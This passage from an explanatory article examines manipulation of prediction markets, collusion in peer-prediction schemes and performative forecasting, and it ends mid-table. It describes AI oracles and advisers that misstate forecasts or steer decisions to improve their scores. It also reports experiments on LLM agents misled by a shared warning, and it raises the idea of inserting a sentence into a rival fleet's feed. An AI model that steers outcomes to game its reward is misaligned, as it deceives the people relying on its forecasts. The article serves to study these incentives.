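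If the stake is large enough and others can't be sure whether it exists, full revelation is impossible. A trader with strong evidence and no stake has no reason to report more than 70%, so a trader with weak evidence and a large stake can report 70% too. The trader who moves second then has to discount even an honest report, because it could have come from someone with a stake. Shared oracles are often in this position, since they may know which account sent a report but not what contracts the account's owner has signed.

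The stake may also lie in another market. Chen, Gao and colleagues discuss work by Dimitrov and Sami in which a trader distorts the price in one market, waits for someone to rely on that price when trading in a market for a related event, and then profits by correcting the second market's price. They also describe Boutilier's proposal to compensate an expert for its interest in a decision, so that the payment and the interest together reward honesty. The payer would have to know how large that interest is.

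### Why a manipulator might improve the forecast

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that attempts to distort a price can make it more accurate. They adapt a model by the economist Albert Kyle in which some traders know something about an asset's value, others trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to their total orders. They add a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the actual price's distance from it. The other traders know the target's probability distribution but not the target itself.

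The average target then has no effect on the price. If traders know that manipulators of this kind usually want a high price, they expect some buying that reflects no information and allow for it. Only the unexpected part of the manipulator's trading moves the price, and it acts like random noise.

Random orders make trading more profitable for people with information. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, doubling the typical size of the random orders leads the informed trader to double its own, because the larger orders are no easier to detect. Its expected profit also doubles, but the price's accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy improves only if the higher profit persuades traders to find out more. Hanson and Oprea conclude that greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can therefore raise average accuracy.

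An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), lists some of the assumptions the argument needs: traders do not mind risk, they can learn more by making an effort, and they are unsure of the manipulator's target. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that the theory gives no absolute guarantee, and he distinguishes the average effect of possible manipulation from the effect of a particular trade. If other people's trades stay the same, a manipulator who buys raises the price.

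That effect may be enough for a rival. A firm that wants its competitor to stay out of one market needs only one bad forecast at the right moment, even if forecasts are better on average. An unknown target also distorts the price if traders are wrong about its distribution. If traders don't suspect that the vaccine maker is in the market, they don't allow for its buying, and the price is too high on average.

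With few traders, the extra profit may attract nobody. Traders may also be unable to buy the missing information. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider with facts that no research could uncover would prove that it was not a manipulator. The reply only repeated the distinction between average and particular effects. The question matters for a shared oracle because the most valuable information a firm can report is often something only it knows. Outsiders who see the firm trade can't tell whether it is acting on private information or trying to manipulate the forecast.

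Correcting a price also takes money. With b at 100, a manipulator pays $51.1 to push the price from 50% to 70%, and other traders pay $33.6 to push it back. Both sums are tied up until the event is settled, so a manipulator with more than about one and a half times the other traders' funds can outlast them by repeating the push. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with simulated bettors. In the simulations, large biased bettors move the price in proportion to their share of all the money in the market, and the distortion lasts longer when the other bettors follow the crowd or learn slowly. In the laboratory, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded, single-minded manipulators could stop a market from producing informative prices.

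Uncertainty about manipulators prevents an honest trader in the flu market from proving its honesty, but in Hanson and Oprea's model it raises the reward for research. The second effect can outweigh the first only if new traders can enter, afford to bet and learn something useful about the event. These conditions are plausible for a national election but much less so for a question that only two firms can investigate.

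### Users who can cause the event

The analysis so far assumes that traders cannot affect the event. As in the Predict-O-Matic story, a user who can cause an unlikely event can profit by betting on it first. If the price is 5% and b is 100, someone who can make the event certain earns up to 100 × ln 20, or about $300. Setting b low enough that this profit is less than the cost of causing the event deters such a user, but it also makes false reports cheap.

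Scoring rules can remove the incentive to cause harm in some cases. Shi, Conitzer and Guo have worked out which proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts without rewarding harmful actions taken in secret, according to Chen, Gao and colleagues. One approach is to add a bonus for the good outcome. Suppose an oracle deducts $10,000 for each point of Brier score, and a forecaster puts the chance of a factory fire at 50%. The expected deduction is $2,500, and the forecaster can avoid it by starting the fire and forecasting 100%. Now suppose the oracle also pays the forecaster $10,000 if there is no fire. Honest forecasting still pays best, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. But arson would now save $2,500 and forfeit an expected $5,000. The forecaster does better by leaving the factory alone whatever the initial chance of fire, provided they have no other reason to burn it down.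 However, the bonus is expensive, and a firm with ten accounts would collect it ten times.

Two users who share control of an outcome can take the oracle's money without communicating. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two users, Alice and Bob, who trade in turn and then each cast a vote of 0 or 1. A share pays the average of the two votes, and trading starts at 50%. Each user has a private signal that an honest voter would report.

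Suppose Alice moves the price to 80% and b is 100. She will then vote 1, because she holds shares that pay more if she does. Bob can also vote 1 and buy until the price is 100%, for a profit of $22.3. If he votes 0 instead, the shares are worth 50 cents, and he makes the same profit by selling until the price falls to 50%. At any price above 80%, he would prefer to vote against her. At 80% he is willing to vote 1 too, and if he does, Alice makes $47.0. Together they then take the full $69.3 that the oracle can lose, and neither vote has to reflect what the voter knows.

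Alice chooses this plan if Bob is likely enough to trade. If he will probably stay away and vote honestly, she does better to forecast his vote, and her price then carries information. In one example, with a quadratic scoring rule and a 75% chance that Bob holds the signal 1, Alice forecasts honestly only if the chance that he won't trade is above about 95%. The model has two voters, and Chakraborty and Das do not apply it to large elections, where one person has little influence. Two dominant firms that trade on next year's prices would be closer to the model, because their trades change what they want to do and so change the outcome.

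### When nobody can check the answer

All these payments depend on someone observing the outcome. Nobody can do that in time for many questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in unemployment or what will happen in fifty years. Peer prediction methods instead pay for a report by comparing it with other people's reports. Shoham and Tennenholtz's payments for correlated inputs are based on the same idea.

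Paying users for agreeing with each other is the obvious method, but it does not produce honest forecasts. Suppose firm A has a good survey result and a true belief of 70%, and the oracle scores A against B's forecast, which B makes without seeing A's. There is a 58% chance that B also has a good result and says 70%, and a 42% chance that B says 30%. B's expected forecast is therefore 53.2%, so under a logarithmic score A does best to report 53.2% instead of 70%.

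Letting B see A's report first removes this reason to hedge but gives A a reason to mislead B. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which the first forecaster's evidence justifies a forecast of either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster has almost no information. If the evidence justifies 49% and the first forecaster reports that, the second stays close to it, and the first scores −0.693. If the first forecaster instead reports 99%, the second follows, and the first forecaster's score rises to about −0.055. The rule gives higher scores for confident agreement than for uncertain agreement, so it rewards a forecaster for making others overconfident.

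Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by comparing each report with the forecast of someone who has seen much more evidence. Users arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k users receive a flat fee. The oracle pays everyone else according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one. If at least k further users have added their own information, an early user's lie has little influence on the final forecast, which is then a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

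The theorem gives a k large enough to make honesty strictly the best policy if everyone else is honest. For surveys that are right 70% of the time, the formula gives k = 6, and it gives a larger k if a user's possible signals have similar effects on the forecast. An operator who wants to score about 50 users would close the market with probability 1/56 after each report, and each user would have about a 10% chance of receiving the flat fee.

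The conditions for truthfulness are demanding:

- Users are rational, don't mind risk and know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs about how the signals and the truth are related.
- Different signals lead a user to different forecasts.
- The signals are independent once the truth is fixed, as in the survey market.
- Every signal source is at least somewhat informative, and no signal is close to conclusive.

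Two other conditions are that each user reports only once and cares only about the payment. But a firm with several accounts can report more than once, and rivals with outside stakes care about more than the payment. In an ordinary prediction market, a manipulator who creates a false price loses money once the outcome is known. Here, if one of the firm's accounts happens to report last, everyone else's payment is based on its false forecast, and the account still receives its flat fee.

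The method also has equilibria in which nobody is honest. If everyone expects the others to give the same answer regardless of the evidence, repeating that answer is the best response. Srinivasan and colleagues make this less attractive by paying only for changes to the forecast, so users who repeat the existing forecast earn nothing. But the first user can still earn money by moving the forecast to the agreed answer. If the market opens at 50% and a group agrees to say 99% whatever it knows, the first member earns $63.7 (with payments scaled by 100, as with b) and can share the money with the others. An honest group whose combined evidence supports only 70% would earn $8.2 in total, apart from the flat fees.

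A careless design makes collusion far more profitable. Suppose that, to pay users sooner, the oracle scores each forecast against the one made a fixed, even number of places later. Users can then alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each forecast completely reverses the previous one and exactly matches the one it is scored against. Under the logarithmic rule, this earns an unlimited payment. Scoring everyone against the final forecast limits the oracle's loss. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest reserving the last k places for trusted forecasters, if the operator has any. If the earlier users were colluding, the trusted forecasters would need their own evidence, because the earlier reports would contain only what the group had agreed to say.

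## Theory: forecasts that change the event they predict

Paying forecasters for accuracy deters lying because their forecasts are compared with what happens, but this works only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. For example, a published warning of a bank run can start one. Researchers call such forecasts performative, a term that the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces to "performative utterances", the philosophers' name for statements, such as promises, that perform an act by being spoken. A performative forecast can still be correct if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the outcome after people react to it.

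### When some forecast stays correct

A public forecast can come true even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon both showed in 1954 that at least one forecast will do so if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without jumps. This contradicted the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people's reactions would make them wrong.

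*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the proof for a single probability as a drawing. Let R(p) be the chance of the event after the oracle publishes the forecast p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there R(p) = p.

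Suppose the chance of an event is 0.3 + 0.5p after the oracle announces a forecast p. The gap (chance minus forecast) is 0.3 at p = 0 and −0.2 at p = 1. It is zero at p = 0.6, so a forecast of 60% is correct.

Finding this number requires knowing how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn this. If readers react only half as strongly as the oracle expects, the chance is 0.3 + 0.25p. Announcing 60% then makes the chance 45%, and the correct forecast would have been 40%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise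 well behaved.

If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. In the example, many cases always occur unless the government imposes distancing, which always prevents them. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%.

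*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an oracle can avoid this problem by randomizing. However erratically people react, it can efficiently learn forecasts that are right on average, even under a large set of statistical checks. In the Covid-19 example, it could choose at random between 49.9% and 50.1%. Half of its forecasts would be followed by many cases, so they would pass a check that treats the two figures as nearly the same. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless, because they may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In this example they are useless to ordinary readers, but a user who knows the government's threshold can tell from the decimal place exactly what will happen, and can bet on it.

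### Why a reward for accuracy distorts the forecast

Even when a correct forecast exists, an oracle that aims for the best expected score may not announce it. If the oracle forecasts a probability p and the true chance is then q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecast's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. When the forecast can change q, the oracle can improve its score by making the event more predictable. The figures below assume q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

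| Forecast | Chance afterwards | Error part | Unpredictability part | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the score improves as the forecast rises. The oracle therefore scores best by forecasting 100%, although by its own calculation the event will then have an 80% chance.

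Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower such a score. Learning fits the world as it is, while steering changes the world into one that is easier to fit. If the oracle raises its forecast from 60% to 100%, its score in the existing world worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. The forecast then changes the world, which improves the score to 0.20.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines this kind of response and adds an audit with an expected fine that grows with the square of the misstatement. If the fine is half the squared misstatement, the oracle in the example announces 70%. If the fine is ten times as large, the oracle announces 61%. No finite fine makes it announce exactly 60%, because the fine for a very small misstatement is almost zero. Combining the fine with a flat fee would work, because the oracle would then gain nothing by steering. But the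 auditor has to know roughly what the right forecast was, and Chan does not see how to impose the fine on an algorithm.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes), there are cases where the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that put some outcome at 0% or 100%.

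The size of the misstatement depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most the steepest slope of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.5, the gap can't exceed 25 percentage points, and the oracle above is off by 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly drawn linear responses. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced list of probabilities and the true one, was 0.10. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another would produce about the same error.

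For questions with two answers, a scoring rule can make the error as small as its designer likes. The oracle gains from steering because it scores higher under one answer than the other, and the designer can keep this difference small, at every forecast, relative to the penalty for a misstatement. The rules that do this use exponential functions, which make the stakes vary enormously from one forecast to another. An expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this accuracy has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the forecast's influence, at least when that influence is small.

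Another option is to train the oracle without rewarding it for how its forecasts change the world. The trainer records the outcomes that followed the last forecast, treats them as given, finds the forecast that fits them best, and repeats. In the example, if the oracle starts by announcing 30%, the chance becomes 45%. It then announces 45%, the chance becomes 52.5%, and with further rounds the forecast approaches 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. They also find that prediction markets end up close to fixed points if each trader is small.

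### Choosing between correct forecasts

An oracle that always announces fixed points is honest, but users can still exploit it. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.06 + 0.9p when the oracle announces p, so the correct forecast is again 60%. A user who wants the event to happen makes a false report that leads the oracle to estimate the chance as 0.07 + 0.9p. The oracle then announces 70%, which makes the true chance 69%. The lie raises the chance of the event by nine percentage points, but the forecast is off by only one.

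A proper scoring rule doesn't deter this user from lying and may even reward the lie. If the oracle rewards the user according to the Brier score of the published forecast, the expected score is 0.240 if the user is honest and 0.214 if it lies (lower is better). At $10,000 a point, the user earns about $260 more by lying, on top of whatever it gains from the event.

A user can manipulate the oracle more when more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because depositors who read a high forecast withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct, with the same expected Brier score of 0.09, so a reward for accuracy does not favor the one that makes the bank less likely to fail.

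When the oracle is retrained on the outcomes of its forecasts, its first forecast determines where it settles. If it first announces a 45% chance that a bank will fail, few failures follow and it settles on 10%, but if it starts at 55%, it settles on 90%. A trader who has bet against the bank's shares therefore needs only enough false reports to raise the first forecast from 45% to 55%. Later checks would not reveal the manipulation, because nine in ten banks with a 90% forecast would fail.

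In a prediction market, this manipulation could pay for itself. If depositors react to the price and the liquidity parameter b is 100, moving the price from 45% to 55% takes about 40 "yes" shares, which cost $20.1. The bank now has a 90% chance of failing, so the "yes" shares are worth $36.1 on average. The manipulator in the earlier examples lost money by creating a false price. Here the manipulator makes an average profit of $16 on the market, in addition to the gain on the bank's shares, because the higher price makes the bank more likely to fail.

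Oesterheld and colleagues have a smoother version, in which the chance of a run after the forecast p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining moves the forecast away from 60%, so an oracle that starts at 61% ends at 90%, and one that starts at 59% ends at 10%. An oracle that instead looks for the best Brier score announces 100%, although a forecast of 10% would have been correct. The bank then has a 94.6% chance of failing, which gives the oracle an expected score of 0.054.

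*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) shows that retraining for accuracy can even favour the worst outcome. In its model, members of a group decide whether to contribute, at a loss to themselves, to preventing a disaster. An oracle predicts what each member will do, and members who trust it contribute only if they expect the group to be exactly one contribution short without them. Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 contributors. If the oracle names exactly 50 people, those 50 contribute and the forecast comes true. If it names 60, nobody thinks their own contribution is needed, so nobody contributes, and the retrained oracle predicts that nobody will. Members then expect the group to fall short of 50 whatever they do, so they still don't contribute and the forecast stays correct for good. Any first forecast that names a number other than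 50 leads to the same result within two rounds.

Bengio and colleagues propose to make this choice openly. In their design, a separate program called the scaffold selects the forecast to publish. If there are several fixed points, it picks one by explicit, audited criteria, and if there are none, it publishes a forecast that comes close. A rule such as "prefer the forecast with the fewest bank failures" would stop the trader from changing the published forecast by moving the oracle's first estimate. But the scaffold still relies on an estimate of how depositors react. If false reports make it appear that depositors will panic at any forecast, the rule won't help, because 10% no longer appears to be correct.

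### Advisers who steer a decision

A forecast often changes an event only by changing someone's decision. The oracle can then make a separate forecast for each option. In the Covid-19 example, it can predict few cases with distancing and many without. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts can be correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the number of cases.

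However, the decision maker can check only the forecast for the option it chooses, which gives the adviser a new reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues use an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, recast here as a business decision. A firm can launch a product in the north, where it has a 50% chance of success, or in the south, where the chance is 25%. It follows the better forecast and pays its adviser by the Brier score, where lower is better. An honest adviser sends the firm north and expects a score of 0.25. An adviser who falsely puts the northern chance at 20% sends the firm south, where an honest forecast of 25% has an expected score of about 0.19. The lie improves the adviser's expected score because failure in the south is easier to predict than the result in the north, and the firm can't check the false forecast because it never launches in the north.

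Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this for all the ways forecasts might influence decisions. They suggest paying only for the error part of the score, not the unpredictability part. The payer must estimate the unpredictability part from at least two outcomes under each option that is chosen. The payer can do this if the firm launches in many towns based on one forecast, but not if it launches only once. Another solution is to pay the adviser a share of the firm's profit, which requires the firm to put a value on every outcome.

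*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a solution that needs neither repetition nor a price for every outcome. The firm consults two or more advisers and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. The firm believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each region and launches in the region where that forecast is highest.

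Suppose both advisers understate the north's chances at 20%, so that the firm goes south. Their scores are equal, so neither gains anything. If one of them switches to the true figure of 50%, the firm goes north. The honest adviser then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the other 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 points from the other. Joint understatement is therefore not an equilibrium. Exaggerating the south's chances also fails, because an adviser who puts them at 60% sends the firm south but loses 0.12 points to a rival who says 25%.

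Advisers no longer gain by steering the firm toward an easier question, because an easier question improves both advisers' scores equally and the improvements cancel out. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the firm takes the best option and all advisers are honest about it. Advisers have no reason to lie about the other options, but no strict reason to be honest about them either. Among rules that treat all advisers, options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this.

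The proof assumes all the advisers know the true probabilities. Rivals usually know different things, and an adviser can then gain again by steering the firm's choice. Suppose both advisers know the north's chance is 50%, but only the first knows the south's is 25%. The second believes it is 40%. The firm averages their forecasts, which Hudson shows is safe for two advisers with the same information. If both report what they believe, the firm goes north and neither earns anything. If the first adviser instead claims the north's chance is 10%, the averages become 30% for the north and 32.5% for the south, so the firm goes south. There the first adviser's better information earns it 0.0225 points, and its false claim about the north doesn't affect its score.

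Advisers must also be independent and have no outside stake. If one company secretly owns both advisers, its total payment is zero whatever they say, so it can have both understate the north's chances at no cost and profit from even a tiny gain from the firm's mistake. If a rival owns only one adviser and the firm believes the most favourable forecast, the rival must put the south's chance just above 50% to mislead the firm. This costs about 0.0625 points, or $625 at $10,000 a point, so the lie is worthwhile only if the rival's outside stake is larger than that.

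Hudson also tested the scheme by training small neural networks in a simulated decision with eight options and eight outcomes. Networks trained only for their own accuracy learned to steer. They forecast the chosen option well, but their forecasts over all the options became less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training kept both accuracy and results improving, and it reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. Both advisers were versions of a single network, so the experiments don't show how advisers with competing owners would behave.

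### Answers that nobody reads

The last approach is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle learns only from the few answers that are randomly hidden. It gets no reward for the answers people read, so it cannot gain by influencing readers. Its best policy is to predict what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

So the published answer may be wrong once people read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation of company profits, the oracle forecasts 6 for a company that then earns 7.8. The fixed point would be 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5). During training, the network's errors fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

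When a forecast serves as a warning, people often want to know what would happen without it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of risks, which are most useful if people act on them and prevent the harm. In its proposed design, the system hides answers only in its planning model, so every real user still gets one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes simply asking the AI to assume that its answer has no influence. But if this assumption flatly contradicts the training data, the data no longer determine the answer, and any probability could seem valid.

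All these methods isolate an oracle from its own answers, but when rivals own separate oracles, hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide the others' answers. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts bank failures, and each hides 1% of its answers at random. Depositors panic if any published forecast is 50% or more, which raises the bank's chance of failing from 10% to 90%. If the second newspaper is publishing forecasts of 90%, the first newspaper's oracle nearly always learns from cases in which depositors have read that figure, so it learns to forecast about 89%. The second oracle learns the same from the first, and their forecasts keep causing panics. Either oracle can learn what depositors do without a forecast only from the one case in 10,000 in which both answers are hidden.

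Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a narrower version of this problem. If the owner of a hidden answer puts the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A single owner can avoid this by not asking twice, but competing newspapers would have to hide their answers at the same times and learn only from those cases. Each would be tempted to publish while the other was silent, since it would then have the only forecast in print.

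Several forecasters can jointly affect the outcome they predict. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the recommendations of several navigation apps together determine commuters' travel times. The paper studies stable states, in which each forecaster's model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. Two newspapers that both forecast a 90% chance of failure would be in such a state, so stability doesn't rule out a harmful forecast.

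Hiding answers also doesn't protect the oracle from false reports. If a trader's false reports lead a counterfactual oracle to estimate a 60% chance that the bank would fail even if nobody read a forecast, publishing that estimate causes a panic, even though the oracle isn't rewarded for causing one.

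## Theory and simulation: rivals who act on the same answer

An honest and accurate public answer can still leave its readers worse off, because each reader knows the others have seen it and cares what they will do. The kind of harm depends on whether the readers want to act alike or differently.

### When users want to act alike

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each want to match an unknown quantity θ, such as next year's demand, and also to match one another. A person's best action is

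a = (1 − r) × E(θ) + r × E(ā),

where ā is the average action, E is the person's own expectation, and r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match the others. Everyone sees a public signal y, which could be an oracle's answer, and each person also has a private signal x. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Call it α for the public signal and β for the private ones.

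Someone who cared only about θ would weight the two signals by their precision, giving the private one β/(α + β). To find what people do when they also care about each other, suppose that everyone puts weight k on the private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private errors cancel out across a large group, so the average action is kθ + (1 − k)y. Putting this into the formula for the best action gives (1 − r + rk) × E(θ) + r(1 − k)y. The private signal enters only through E(θ), so its total weight is (1 − r + rk) × β/(α + β). In equilibrium this must equal k, which gives

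k = (1 − r)β / (α + (1 − r)β).

If the signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, then k is one third, so people put two thirds of their weight on the public signal instead of one half. The extra weight makes sense because the public signal is the better guide to what others will do, although it is no better as a guide to θ. If the oracle's answer is 9 units too high, the average action is 6 units too high instead of 4.5. A user who shifts the answer with a false report likewise moves the average action by two thirds of the shift instead of half.

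Morris and Shin measure the harm by the average squared distance between people's actions and θ. With both precisions set to 1, this distance is 0.56 in this example, compared with 0.50 if people weighted the signals by precision. It would be 1 without any public signal, so the answer does far more good than harm. The answer would do net harm only if people cared more about matching each other and the answer were much less precise. The figures below are for r = 0.75.

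| Precision of the public answer, relative to a private signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public answer | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 |
| One half | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.68 |

Svensson (2006) argued that the result, which many readers took as a case against openness by central banks, is really a case for it. More public precision lowers welfare only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which peaks at one eighth when r = 0.75. If r is 0.5 or less, more precision always helps. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with its staff and data, would have information less than an eighth as precise as a single private forecaster's. An answer at least as precise as a private signal is also always better than no answer.

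In a reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but pointed out that they assume independent errors. In their example, with r = 0.5, two people's private signals share an error, such as a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom. The central bank has two equally precise sources, one of which contains the same error. If the bank publishes its best estimate, the average of the two, people's average squared error is 0.39. If it ignores the contaminated source, its published figure is less precise, but people's error falls to 0.35. Svensson preferred to assume that the contaminated source carries only half as much of the shared error, in which case publishing the best estimate lowers people's error to 0.20.

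This exchange applies to AI oracles because a model that has read the same news as its users is likely to share their errors. So even if a model has a good forecasting record, publishing its answers may not help people who are trying to anticipate each other.

### When users need to keep apart

Rivals often want to act differently from each other. For example, a firm usually produces less when it expects its competitors to produce more. Morris and Shin model this by reversing the sign of the second term, so that the best action is E(θ) − ρ × E(ā). With equally precise signals and ρ = 0.5, the private signal gets 60% of the weight. People then rely too little on the public answer, because acting on private information helps them avoid doing what everyone else does. But users who get all their information from one oracle have no private signals to act on.

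An oracle's correct answer can make everyone worse off if they all act on it. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, A and B, and each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers who choose it. If drivers split evenly, everyone's journey takes 60 minutes. If the oracle correctly reports that road B was quieter yesterday and everyone switches to it, the journey takes 100 minutes, and tomorrow the oracle will recommend road A.

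*Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2019) studies how an oracle can avoid this. If users choose the best option given the forecast, a forecast that comes true is also an equilibrium, so nobody regrets following it. Such a forecast exists in the paper's model of a large population because users' preferences differ. Identical users all respond to a forecast in the same way, which makes them hard to coordinate.

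To find the fixed point, the oracle moves its forecast only part of the way towards the latest outcome. Suppose a forecast that 50% of drivers will take road A is correct, but each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the actual share by 1.5 points. A forecast of 60% then leads to an actual share of 35%. If the oracle forecasts 35% next, 72.5% of drivers take road A, and its errors keep growing. If it instead moves 40% of the way from 60 to 35, it forecasts 50%, which is correct. The right fraction depends on how strongly people react.

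Geiger and colleagues tried the method in a campus cafeteria with about 400 customers a day, publishing a daily forecast of the queue in an app. Over 35 days, the forecast's mean squared error was 69.6, against 74.3 for a forecast that averaged past days. Only 15 to 45 people a day used the app. The comparison measured only forecast accuracy, so it isn't evidence that anyone waited less.

Several oracles can overshoot together even if each is cautious. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models forecasters who repeatedly adjust their predictions of the same outcome, which falls as their predictions rise. They settle on accurate forecasts if they adjust slowly enough relative to their combined influence. But at any fixed speed, enough additional influence can make the system chaotic, so that tiny initial differences grow until nobody can predict the result. One example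 is a market that more and more hedge funds enter.

### A warning that emptied a road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the two-road game for 60 rounds with 50 AI agents, all using the same small GPT model. Each agent had access to its own recent journey times. The researchers varied only the message that all the agents received.

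| Daily message | Typical journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was quieter | 64 minutes |
| Which road was quieter, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

The warning kept about 96% of the agents on the crowded road, which prevented the congestion it had predicted on the other. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 if it alone had switched. Hardly any agents switched, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

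The warning also lengthened journeys for models from two other companies, but only by about three to five minutes. Letting the original model reason before choosing reduced its average journey under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so more reasoning does not always help. The instructions told all agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this crowding.

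Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the road named in the warning and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80.

This experiment shows what a manipulator could gain, although nobody in it was trying to manipulate the agents. A driver who could add one sentence to a rival fleet's traffic feed might clear a road for their own use. The sentence could even be true, since it would only say that congestion was possible. Ezaki and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In groups of 20 agents, the typical journey took 65 minutes when 5 got the warning and the other 15 got yesterday's times, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and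 95 when everyone did.

AI agents seem to be bad in general at choosing different answers from each other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people and pairs of AI models to name something, such as a city. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing.

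Ballestero and colleagues use hiring to show the harm this can do. In their example, half the applicants are highly productive, and each of two firms can hire a quarter of all applicants. Each firm's AI screens either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both screen CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one screens CVs and the other letters, 73% are, because a good applicant with a poor CV can still be hired by the firm that screens letters.

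### More information, longer journeys

In Ezaki's game, a driver could avoid the harm by switching roads. Drivers can also lose from better information when everyone is already taking the best route they know. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) defines the paradox as a case where some users learn of more roads and their own journeys get longer. It generalizes Braess's paradox, in which building a new road slows everyone down.

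In one of their examples (names and units added here), drivers can take a bypass all the way or go through a town in two stages.

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Main road (first stage) | 5 per thousand drivers |
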